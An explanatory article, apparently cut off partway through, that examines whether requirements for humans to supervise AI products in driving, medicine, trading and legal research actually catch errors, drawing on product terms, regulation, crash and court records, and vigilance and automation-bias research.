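# Human supervision requirements in AI products for driving, medicine, trading and law, and whether they work

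## What does a human supervision requirement ask of the user?

Many AI products do a job but leave a person responsible for the result. A car steers itself, but its driver must keep watching the road. A chatbot explains a blood test and refers the user to a doctor, a research tool drafts a legal argument for a lawyer to verify, and a brokerage app prepares a trade that the customer must approve. A supervision requirement is any rule, instruction or product feature that makes a person responsible for watching, checking or approving what an AI system does. Companies write them into manuals, pop-up windows and contracts, and courts and regulators add their own.

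*Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of Tesla's Model Y owner's manual, describes software (FSD) that changes lanes, turns at junctions and parks at the destination, but it also tells the owner, "You are driving Model Y at all times." FSD is a Level 2 system on the scale of driving automation published by the engineering body SAE International, which means that it steers and controls speed while the human driver must supervise at all times. NHTSA (2022), the American road safety regulator, calls Level 2 "a driver support feature".

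Companies in the other fields word the requirement differently. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* (2026), a help page for a feature that lets Americans connect their medical records to ChatGPT, describes the feature as "designed to support, not replace, medical care". It says the feature is not intended for diagnosis or treatment and directs anyone with urgent symptoms to professional help. Lawyers who search for cases with LexisNexis accept its *General Terms and Conditions* (2025), which state that AI systems "may not be accurate or error-free" and that users "are responsible for verifying any information". Robinhood (2026), an American retail broker, states in capital letters in the agreement for its Cortex Assistant that the assistant is not an investment advisor and gives no investment advice. The agreement also makes the customer "solely responsible" for verifying the assistant's answers.

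### How strong is the requirement?

All four companies put the user in charge, but what happens to a user who pays no attention varies considerably. A disclaimer is a supervision requirement stated only in words, and nothing in the product checks whether the user follows it. An enforced requirement is one that the product or an institution checks, with a consequence for ignoring it. There are several steps between a disclaimer and the strictest enforcement.

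| Form of requirement | What the user has to do | What follows if the user does not |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | Read the instruction and act on it | Nothing |
| Click to confirm | Press a button | The product does not proceed |
| Professional duty with sanctions | Check the work before relying on it | A court or professional body may punish, if it finds out |
| Monitoring with escalating alerts | Keep attending while sensors watch | Warnings, then loss of the feature |
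| Hard block | Stay inside a limit built into the product | The action does not go through |

The requirements are ordered by how hard they are to ignore, though the middle of the order is debatable. A judge's fine hurts more than a warning chime, but it comes months later and only if somebody notices the mistake, while a driver-monitoring camera reacts during the same drive.

OpenAI's health notice is the weakest of these requirements. OpenAI describes no step at which ChatGPT checks whether the user has seen a doctor. The same feature protects privacy more strongly. Before ChatGPT passes health data to another connected app, extra safeguards check that the sharing matches the request, and the user may have to confirm some sensitive actions. OpenAI uses only a written notice to guard against users relying on a wrong reading of a lab result.

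Taken by itself, the LexisNexis clause is also a disclaimer. Luminance's *AI and Legal Disclaimer*, which covers the use of LexisNexis's Protégé assistant through another legal AI platform, pairs the clause with a small practical aid by explaining that a citation without a link is one the system could not independently verify. The lawyer still has to do the checking, but can start with the unlinked citations.

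Robinhood's Cortex Assistant fills in an order ticket, and Robinhood promises that no transaction goes through until the customer has reviewed the price, quantity, order type and fees and tapped the final button. The app can detect the tap but not whether the customer reviewed the order, so Robinhood enforces the approval but only requests the review. Tesla's set-up procedure has the same gap, since the owner switches FSD on by touching Yes "after carefully reading and understanding the popup window".

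Some supervision requirements rely on the user's professional duty rather than on controls in the product. Thomson Reuters' *AI Usage Policy* (2026) forbids customers of the legal publisher to use its AI in preparing legal, medical, financial or other professional advice unless a licensed or qualified professional first reviews the output. The company's *Product Specific Terms for Legal Products and Services with AI Functionality* (2026) make that policy part of the contract. Neither document provides a way to check that the review took place. The profession and the courts enforce the duty. Colbert (2026), who runs the company's litigation product, writes in *If You Can’t Verify It, You Can’t Sign It* that "a brief carries your name." UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a new court rule requiring filings to verify that the authorities they rely on exist and are accurately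 cited. The duty still applies when the user buys a specialist tool, and the library also cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that put the rate of invented material in legal research systems at 17% to 33%.

Tesla enforces supervision automatically through driver monitoring, which uses a cabin camera to infer whether the driver is watching the road. If the driver repeatedly looks away, the screen shows a warning. If the camera cannot see the driver's hands and arms, the screen shows a prompt to apply slight force to the steering wheel. These attention reminders escalate, and a driver who ignores them all loses FSD for the rest of the drive, which is called a lockout. If the driver still does not steer, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its warning flashers and slows to a stop. Tesla counts each lockout as a "strikeout". Five strikeouts lead to a one-week suspension,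 and a single strikeout lapses after three and a half days without another. Drivers who use a device to fool the monitoring risk a permanent ban.

FSD also has a hard block. It will not start from Park if the car detects no suitable driver in the seat or an unbuckled belt. The clearest hard block is in trading. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* explains how customers can connect an outside AI agent (software that carries out tasks on its own) and let it trade without approving each order. The agent can trade only in one dedicated account, and InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* notes that it can use only the money the customer has deposited there. For these agents, Robinhood replaced the click that Cortex requires with a limit on the money they can use. The limit caps the loss but does not improve the trades, and Robinhood warns that customers may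 lose their entire investment.

### Watching, checking and setting limits

The word "supervision" covers three different jobs, and a person who is good at one may be poor at another.

The driver has to watch continuously, because harm can follow an error within seconds and there is no draft to correct first. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* warns that a Model S "can suddenly swerve even when driving conditions appear normal". It also tells drivers never to predict where the software will stop or continue through an intersection, which means they must stay alert even on familiar roads. They must also watch the road rather than rely on the screen, which may leave out things that the software takes into account.

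In law and medicine, the user mostly has to check a finished output. A brief doesn't change while the lawyer reviews it, so the lawyer can take an hour and compare it with outside sources. Colbert lists tracing the output to its source, checking that the source is still good law, and inspecting the reasoning that connects the two. A doctor who uses clinical decision support, software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care, can compare the recommendation with the patient and the chart. Someone at home with a chatbot usually has neither the training nor anything to compare the answer with. The health notice therefore leaves the check to a clinician, and the user has to decide whether to see one, find one, and tell them what the chatbot wrote.

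A Cortex order ticket is also a finished output. The customer can easily check whether it matches their request by reading four fields. Judging whether the trade is sensible is much harder, and the ticket has no information that helps with that.

Agentic trading shifts much of the user's supervision to before the agent acts. One of Robinhood's sample instructions has the agent buy $100 of a stock every time the price falls 2% or more in a day. Customers choose the rule and the amount in advance, so they have to anticipate what could go wrong. They must also keep watching once the agent is running. Robinhood's disclosure makes them responsible for monitoring positions and ensuring that the agent operates as intended, while warning that AI-driven strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". Robinhood notifies customers of each trade after the agent has placed it.

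### Four kinds of work

People who defend or attack a supervision requirement often have different purposes in mind. One is to change behaviour, so that drivers look at the road and patients book the appointment. Another is to catch errors, so that fewer of the system's mistakes do damage. Changed behaviour does not guarantee this, because a person can check dutifully and still accept a wrong answer, which psychologists call automation bias. A third purpose is to make the user responsible when something goes wrong. A fourth is to keep the product in a lighter legal category, as a driver's aid rather than a self-driving car, or an information service rather than an adviser.

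The last two can succeed even when the first two fail. Alongside its verification clause, LexisNexis excludes liability for errors or omissions in its service and caps any liability at the customer's direct damages or a year's payments, whichever is less. To the extent the law allows, these terms protect the company equally well no matter how many citations its customers check.

Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, is the best-documented case. When NHTSA widened its investigation in 2022, it noted that Tesla characterised Autopilot as a Level 2 system, and it set out to learn whether the technology was "undermining the effectiveness of the driver's supervision". The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* reports that in 11 of the crashes NHTSA had studied, the drivers had their hands on the wheel but took no evasive action in the last two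 to five seconds. These drivers were passing the car's own check on their engagement. In December 2023 Tesla conceded in a recall report that the system's controls might be insufficient to prevent misuse. NHTSA concluded that a "weak driver engagement system" did not suit what Autopilot allowed drivers to do, and that this mismatch had created a "critical safety gap". Autopilot remained a Level 2 system throughout, because the requirement to supervise was enough to classify it as one, even though it did too little to keep drivers attentive.

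That finding does not necessarily apply to today's camera-based monitoring, but the same tension has returned in another form. Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Tesla how requiring drivers to stay attentive was consistent with a function that appeared to promote FSD to drowsy drivers. She also quoted a public statement that a coming update would "reduce the need for driver attention".

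### What would count as evidence?

For changed behaviour the evidence is fairly direct: watch what users do with the requirement and without it. Error-catching takes more. Let *e* be the share of outputs that the system gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the supervisor catches and puts right, and *w* the share of correct outputs that the supervisor wrongly changes. The residual error, the share of cases still wrong after the human check, is then

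*e*(1 − *c*) + *w*(1 − *e*).

The check helps only if the residual error is below *e*. Suppose a system errs in 2% of cases, and its supervisor catches half the errors but spoils 1% of the correct answers. The residual error is then 1.98%, because the spoiled answers cancel nearly all the benefit, although the supervisor can truthfully point to many good catches. Researchers can measure these rates by planting known errors and counting how many of them supervisors catch, or by randomly assigning groups to different requirements and comparing the results.

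Public records cannot show what share of a system's errors supervisors catch, because they include only the errors supervisors missed. This is the missing-denominator problem. Suppose a register contains 100 accidents in which a supervisor missed a system's error. The register would look the same whether the system made 125 such errors in all, of which supervisors caught 20%, or 100,000, of which they caught 99.9%.

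American crash data leave out the software errors that drivers catch. Under NHTSA's standing order, companies must report a crash involving a Level 2 system if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag or struck a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. A driver who brakes in time generates no report. NHTSA cautions that it does not adjust the figures for the number of vehicles or the miles they travel, which manufacturers know but do not report to it. The crash count is also incomplete. NHTSA says that many cars record or transmit little data, and a manufacturer may not hear of a crash unless the owner gets in touch, so a brand with better data links can look more dangerous than it is. IIHS, the research institute that American motor insurers fund, has urged the agency to require standardised reporting of miles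 travelled. That would improve the data by allowing a crash rate per mile, but it would still not count the errors that drivers caught. Records of drivers taking over from the software would come closer, provided someone could separate the takeovers that corrected an error from those in which the driver simply wanted to steer.

Court records have the same limitation. Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar, keeps a public database of decisions about AI-invented material, typically citations of nonexistent court decisions or quotations. By May 2026 it held 1,455 cases. Charlotin warns in *AI Hallucination Cases* that it does not track the "necessarily wider" universe of all fake citations. A case enters the database only if someone notices the invention and a court addresses it in a decision, so false citations that lawyers remove before filing are not counted. A rising count could therefore mean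 that lawyers check less, that more of them use AI, or that judges have become more suspicious. A sanction does show that a court held the lawyer responsible, but assigning responsibility is different from catching errors.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* reports that over 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. This figure does not measure how many of them needed a doctor or how many saw one.

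## Why do companies and regulators keep these requirements?

Companies and regulators keep supervision requirements, even though they make products less useful, partly because the software still makes mistakes and partly because the law is more lenient toward supervised products. Without the requirements, a car would be worth more because its owner could sleep on the drive home, and a legal research tool would save more time because nobody would have to look up its citations.

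### The software still makes mistakes

The 17% to 33% rate that UNC Law Library cites for legal research comes from a 2024 test. Varun Magesh and colleagues put just over 200 legal questions to commercial research tools and scored the answers by hand, counting both unsupported and invented material. The vendors have since updated their products, so today's rate may be quite different.

At the start of 2026, Utah began a pilot that let Doctronic, a health technology company, use an AI system to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions, with a physician reviewing every renewal in the first phase. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, or about 6.5% of all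 requests, they first wanted more information, such as a lab result.

That 9% could be higher or lower than the true error rate. A doctor who asks for a lab result has not shown that the renewal was wrong, and the physicians may have missed errors in renewals they agreed with, because they judged each case on information that the AI had gathered. Before the launch, Doctronic told regulators that its system matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Doctronic reviewed those cases itself, and treating an urgent complaint is a different task from renewing a prescription. Still, the gap between the two results is a good reason to test a system on the task it will actually do.

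NHTSA's crash reports cannot be used to calculate an equivalent rate for driver assistance because they do not include how much the systems were used. In trading, profits and losses alone do not show how often an assistant's suggestions were bad, because chance can make a sensible trade lose money or a foolish one profitable.

Even a high error rate does not prove that a human check is the right remedy, because a company could instead restrict the product to tasks it does well, as some have done.

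### A watching driver changes the category of the car

SAE International's levels of driving automation depend on how the work is divided between the system and the person.

| Level | What the system does | Who must respond to trouble on the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or intervenes briefly, as in emergency braking | The driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | The driver, who does the rest of the driving |
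| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver, who must watch throughout |
| 3 | Drives under set conditions | The system, until it asks the person to take over |
| 4 | Drives under set conditions | The system, which can bring the car to a safe stop without help |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | The system |

The duty to watch the road passes from the driver to the system at Level 3. Manufacturers assign a level based on how they designed the feature to be used, not how well the software drives, so a car can go for hours without needing the driver to intervene and still be Level 2.

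In California, a company needs a state permit to test or deploy an autonomous vehicle on public roads. State law does not count a car as autonomous if its assistance system cannot drive without a person's active control or monitoring. A manufacturer that requires the driver to watch can therefore sell the car without this permit and gain experience on public roads while customers supervise it.

### When decision support is not a medical device

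American medical law has a similar boundary. Software intended to support diagnosis or treatment is normally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The agency explains its current reading of the exemption in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software has to meet all four of these conditions:

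- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, rather than to a patient.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

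The last condition is a supervision requirement. To meet it, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the software and on what kinds of patients. It also wants the software to point out missing or unexpected data about the patient. Software for urgent decisions fails the condition because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. Here the FDA cites automation bias, which it says increases when there is too little time to consider other information.

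The FDA's earlier interpretation of these conditions, published in 2022, drew criticism, as the law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). In the new guidance, the FDA says it will not enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One example is a tool that predicts a patient's risk of heart disease and stroke from their weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would still regulate the same tool as a device if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

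A developer qualifies for the exemption by making review possible. Nobody has to show that doctors carry it out, although the FDA suggests that some developers may need to test whether users can follow the explanation. Software can therefore avoid device regulation even if busy doctors skip the review.

Software that makes recommendations to patients cannot use the exemption, though the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some products. This may explain why OpenAI's health notice rules out use for diagnosis and treatment, since whether software counts as a device depends largely on its intended use.

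### General information and personal advice

In investment law, the boundary depends on how personal the advice is. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, a business paid to advise others about securities is an investment adviser, which generally has to register and owes its clients a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in their interest. The Act excludes publishers of genuine financial publications with a general and regular circulation. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to Christopher Lowe, who kept selling investment newsletters after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) revoked his firm's registration. The Court let him continue because he did not tailor his commentary to any subscriber's portfolio.

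A chatbot that discusses a customer's own holdings looks much less like a newsletter. Robinhood's statement that Cortex gives no investment advice cannot by itself settle whether the company is acting as an adviser, because the Act defines advisers by what they do. Brokers have a separate exclusion for advice that is solely incidental to their brokerage business and earns them no special compensation. In 2019 the SEC took the position that a broker with unlimited discretion over a customer's account falls outside that exclusion. The customer's final tap on a Cortex order ticket therefore has legal value even if the customer never spots an error, because it leaves the decision to trade with the customer. Trading firms that run their own algorithms face separate control rules.

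Bans on the unauthorised practice of law raise much the same question. Every American state has one, and although definitions vary, courts commonly ask whether someone applied the law to a particular person's situation. In 1967 New York's highest court allowed Norman Dacey, who was not a lawyer, to sell *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of forms and instructions, because he had not advised any reader individually. An AI tool that drafts a contract from the user's own facts goes well beyond a book of forms. But if a lawyer reviews and adopts the draft, the lawyer is practising law with the software as a tool. Thomson Reuters requires a qualified professional to review any AI output used in legal advice. This rule may protect clients from mistakes, but it also helps the company avoid the accusation that its software practises law.

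### What European law will require

In the European Union, human oversight will become a separate legal duty for AI systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk. The current text of the rule, the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the organisation that uses it. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely.

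Article 14 also mentions automation bias by name, which is unusual in a statute. Providers must enable overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency to rely too heavily on the system. But overseers who know about the bias may still fail to resist it, and Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many errors they catch. The rule is more concrete for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

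*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) identifies three purposes that lawmakers and scholars attach to human oversight: correcting error and bias, making a person accountable for a system that cannot be liable, and bringing empathy into decisions. It concludes that the EU AI Act only partly supports these purposes. Overseers may trust the system too much or lack the time or knowledge to challenge it, and the Act has no provisions on how organisations should manage oversight or how long it should last.

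Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed it in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because the technical standards and the national bodies that assess compliance were behind schedule. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. For AI in regulated products, including medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, as the law firm White & Case explains in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their makers change the design significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

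Article 14 will mainly affect medicine, rather than driving, trading or law. Cars fall under separate vehicle-approval legislation, which the EU would have to amend to introduce comparable oversight rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that assists judges, but not a private lawyer's research tool or a retail trading assistant. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which is one of the main grounds for classing AI as high-risk. Whether a system has a safety function depends on the provider's stated purpose, and AI intended solely for user assistance, convenience or better performance does not have one. Companies in Europe, like those in America, can therefore influence a product's legal category by how they describe its purpose.

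### Someone has to answer for the result

A licensing board can discipline a doctor and a judge can fine a lawyer, but neither can discipline or fine software. Corrêa and colleagues describe two functions of liability, compensating victims and deterring careless conduct, and both require someone who can pay or fear the consequences. Keeping a professional in charge leaves patients and clients with a person to complain about and sue.

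Utah's Medical Licensing Board also made a clinical argument. In April 2026 it asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. TechTarget quotes the board's view that a renewal requires "reassessment and clinical decision-making" to adjust doses and to check for side effects and drug interactions. This is a good argument if doctors do that work when they renew a prescription, but a doctor can be fully answerable for a renewal without reviewing it closely. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says that covering clinicians often approve refills from a queue with limited review of recent lab results, though it concedes that precise national data are scarce.

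Companies also hope that putting the user in charge will protect them from lawsuits. In its terms of service, Doctronic claimed that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that its services created a doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy responded that Doctronic was now helping to issue prescriptions and exercising the kind of clinical judgment that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause and not applying the cap to renewals under the pilot.

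Doctronic had meanwhile bought malpractice insurance that, according to Becker's Hospital Review, holds its AI to the same standard of accountability as a physician. The clause may have been boilerplate from the company's wider telehealth service. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar whose commentary TechTarget cites, also found the state's contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures a patient. Courts do not always enforce such disclaimers, but a company can still benefit if customers believe them and never sue.

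### Products without a supervising user

Some companies have dropped the requirement and accepted other obligations instead. Waymo's driverless taxis are Level 4 vehicles, so passengers have no duty to watch the road. The company operates them in defined service areas. In California, it needs permits that specify where and under what conditions the cars may drive, and at least $5 million in insurance or equivalent financial security. Waymo still relies on remote staff, whom it employs and trains, to advise the software in confusing situations.

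In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina, without a clinician interpreting the images. In a trial of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the system detected about 87% of cases that were more than mild and correctly cleared about 90% of the patients without such disease. It is for adults with diabetes not previously diagnosed with retinopathy, and clinics have to use a specified camera. The maker carries malpractice insurance. Because the software analyses images, it would have counted as a medical device even if a doctor reviewed every result, so the company had less to gain from requiring that review.

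Automated investment managers such as Betterment and Wealthfront choose and trade investments without asking the customer to approve each transaction. They register as investment advisers, a legal category that other companies try to avoid with disclaimers, and owe their clients a fiduciary duty.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* presents Doctronic's system as "the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills". State and federal law do not normally let software handle prescriptions, but Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived the requirements and that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. According to Becker's Hospital Review, physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, after which the AI would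 renew prescriptions in that class by itself. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, instead describes a review covering the first 250 patients.

Doctronic's AI may renew only about 190 common medicines that a licensed provider has already prescribed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy excluded controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine lab monitoring. The system must pass uncertain cases to a physician, and Doctronic sends the state regular reports. The office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that after about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic itself analysed the cases in which its AI and the supervising clinicians disagreed, and rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. An outside team found vulnerabilities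 when it tried to misuse the system.

The clean record is weak evidence of how the AI would perform alone, because a licensed practitioner was still authorising every prescription at that point.

In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed bringing doctors back permanently for some of the riskier drugs. It wanted to remove flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. For certain blood thinners, doctors would see patients at intervals suited to the risk instead of having to approve every renewal. Patients would answer screening questions before each refill, see a physician at around day 90 and have a physician review twice a year after that.

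### Prudence or cost-shifting?

Supporters see supervision requirements as ordinary prudence, because nobody knows in advance how a new system will fail, and a person who understands the task can notice problems that its developers never tested for. A supervised release also produces evidence. For example, Utah required doctors to review Doctronic's recommendations, so it now knows how often doctors hesitate over them. On this view, a supervision requirement is temporary, and a regulator can relax it for tasks where the system proves reliable.

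The less charitable interpretation is that companies use these requirements to make customers check the product without pay and take the blame for errors they miss, while the company avoids a clinical trial, a driving permit or registration as an adviser. Doctronic's malpractice clause and Tesla's weak monitoring of drivers using Autopilot both fit this interpretation well.

A company can want supervision to work and also want to shift costs, so its actions are a more useful guide than guesses about its intentions. If it wants supervision to work, it should give users the means and time to check, measure how many errors they miss, and change the product when they miss too many. A company that only wants to shift costs can just add a sentence to its terms requiring supervision. American and European rules on decision support and oversight require somewhat more, since developers have to make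 review possible, but they largely don't require companies to measure how many errors users miss.

Supervision requirements can also do harm, because people who cannot get a supervisor may go without the service. When critics argued that Doctronic's AI should see a patient's full health record before renewing a prescription, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agreed that the record would help, especially with chronic disease. But it cited an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and research linking missed medication to about 125,000 American deaths a year. It therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free telehealth appointment. Patients who refuse both would be asked why, but could still renew.

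## Can a person reliably supervise a system that is usually right?

A supervision requirement reduces errors only if the supervisor notices them, and people get worse at noticing errors as the errors become rarer. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1940s, when people were watching radar screens.

### Watching for something that seldom happens

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching for blips from German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter about tank crews, reports that the operators missed more blips the longer they watched, despite extensive training and an obvious reason to do well. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

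Mackworth devised the Clock Test, a simple imitation of the job. As Shalev explains in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface, one step per second. The pointer skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, and participants had to report each skip. It therefore moved normally 99% of the time. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Later researchers found this decline, which they call the vigilance decrement, in many other tasks. At least half of the decline usually comes in the first 15 minutes.

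Mackworth also tried several remedies. A half-hour break restored performance completely, and feedback on results reduced or removed the decline. A telephone message encouraging participants to try harder improved performance sharply, although waiting for the call had made them worse overall. In another version, participants also watched a display of an aircraft, and warning them to expect more signals when it entered a danger zone had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, treats the phone call as a useful interruption and concludes that urging people to be attentive does not help. An instruction in an owner's manual to stay alert resembles the danger warning much more than the break.

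Researchers still disagree about the cause. People may become worse at telling a signal from a normal movement, or they may briefly stop looking. They may also become more reluctant to report a doubtful signal because they have learned how rare signals are. Many experiments support this last explanation, though *The vigilance decrement* describes a 2021 experiment by McCarley and Yamani that found evidence of all three.

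The remedy for missed errors depends on why the supervisor misses them. A tired supervisor needs a break, but one who has correctly learned that the software is nearly always right may let doubtful outputs through even when rested, and needs to see more errors. Observers detect a larger share of signals when signals are frequent, and practising with frequent signals first improves their detection later, even when signals become rare.

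Laboratory tasks are duller than most jobs, and performance does not always decline. In some experiments, observers monitored 6 to 36 sources for several hours with little decline, although they missed signals throughout. The clock experiments apply most directly to drivers and much less to lawyers checking a finished brief.

### Why better automation makes the job harder

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), writing about industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable. They then leave the operator whatever they could not automate, which often includes taking over when something goes wrong. At that point the operator needs more skill than usual, because the process is behaving abnormally, but has had less practice. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. People who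 ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to learn what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over within seconds must act on very little information.

Bainbridge cited Mackworth's work to argue that nobody can watch effectively for rare faults for more than about half an hour, so an automatic alarm has to do it. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. People can likewise press Robinhood's approval button without noticing what they are approving.

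Bainbridge also objected that checking the computer's decisions is "an impossible task" for the operator. Companies install a computer because it can make certain decisions faster than a person and take more factors into account. The operator therefore can't follow those decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, that judgement is also a poor basis for accepting or rejecting its decisions.

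A person can supervise many AI products that outperform them, because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Software can search thousands of cases faster than any lawyer, but the lawyer can quickly find out whether a cited case exists. Supervision is probably harder when the output is a forecast, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending, because the supervisor has no answer to look up and can only compare the forecast with their own.

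### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking a system less because it has usually worked. Automation bias, or relying too heavily on a system's output, leads to two kinds of error. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no alert, as when a driver does not brake because no warning sounded. An error of commission is following bad advice from the system despite evidence against it, as when a driver follows the navigation system past a no-entry sign.

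Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and attributed both problems largely to how people divide their attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Mackworth's participants failed with almost nothing to do except watch, so either too much work or too little can undermine supervision.

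Both experts and beginners become complacent, and practice alone does not prevent it. Training can reduce some aspects of automation bias, but the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to check the system's output. Awareness of the bias, which the EU AI Act asks for, is therefore unlikely to be enough.

### What is a check worth?

Checking less can also be a sensible decision, and some arithmetic shows when. With *e* again the system's error rate, let *r* be the share of outputs that the supervisor checks and *d* the share of errors that a check finds and corrects. The supervisor catches a fraction *rd* of the errors, so the residual error is

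*e*(1 − *rd*).

A check is worth making if it costs less than *e* × *d* × the loss from an error. The table assumes that a check finds 80% of errors and that each uncaught error costs $1,000.

| System's error rate | Share of outputs checked | Residual error | Value of each check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 0.4% | $16 |
| 2% | 25% | 1.6% | $16 |
| 0.5% | 100% | 0.1% | $4 |
| 0.5% | 10% | 0.46% | $4 |

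The second system makes a quarter as many errors as the first. But if its users respond by checking only a tenth of its outputs, the final error rate is 0.46%, slightly worse than the 0.4% that the first system achieves with full checking. They would need to check a quarter of the outputs to reach 0.4%, which is still only a quarter of the work.

These figures probably overstate the share of the better system's errors that supervisors catch, because they hold *d* constant and the vigilance experiments suggest that people find a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. The figures also leave out mistakes that supervisors introduce. Suppose supervisors wrongly change 1% of the correct outputs they check. Checking would still improve the first system's results, because it would remove errors from 1.6% of outputs and add errors to just under 1%. It would make the second system's results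 worse, because it would remove errors from only 0.4%.

At a wage of $60 an hour, $16 buys 16 minutes of checking and $4 buys four. If an error caused a $1 million loss, checking an output from the better system would be worth $4,000, so even a slow and expensive check can make sense in medicine. Supervisors can get more from their time by choosing what to check. Suppose a warning marked 10% of the better system's outputs, and those contained half of its errors. The error rate among the marked outputs would be 2.5%, and each check would be worth $20. Checking only those outputs would reduce the system's overall error rate to 0.3%, compared with 0.46% from checking a random tenth. Luminance's advice about citations without links could help lawyers choose what to check, if those citations are wrong more often than the others.

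The person who checks a system's output often bears little of the loss that checking prevents. If a supervisor bears a tenth of a $1,000 loss, checking the first system is worth only $1.60 to them, but $16 overall. A lawyer who skips a check saves time, while the client may lose the case. Court fines shift some of that loss back to the lawyer. A software company that has excluded its liability neither does the checking nor bears the loss from errors, so it has no reason to limit how much checking it demands. Its terms can require customers to verify everything, even where verification costs more than it saves.

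### Green's argument against oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues against supervision requirements in the public sector. Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, official guidance and material on two disputed risk-scoring tools. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen emphasise human discretion. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement but don't define it precisely.

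Green starts from the premise that these policies let governments use algorithms that people distrust, as long as a person oversees them. This protects the public only if the overseer can recognise bad outputs, override them and consider what the algorithm leaves out.

Green argues that people mostly cannot reliably supervise such a system. Police in London judged three times as many matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct as actually were. American judges regularly override tools that score a defendant's risk, but typically in harmful ways. They often detain people whom the tool recommended releasing, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explaining an algorithm's output does not reliably help, because explanations can lead people to trust wrong recommendations.

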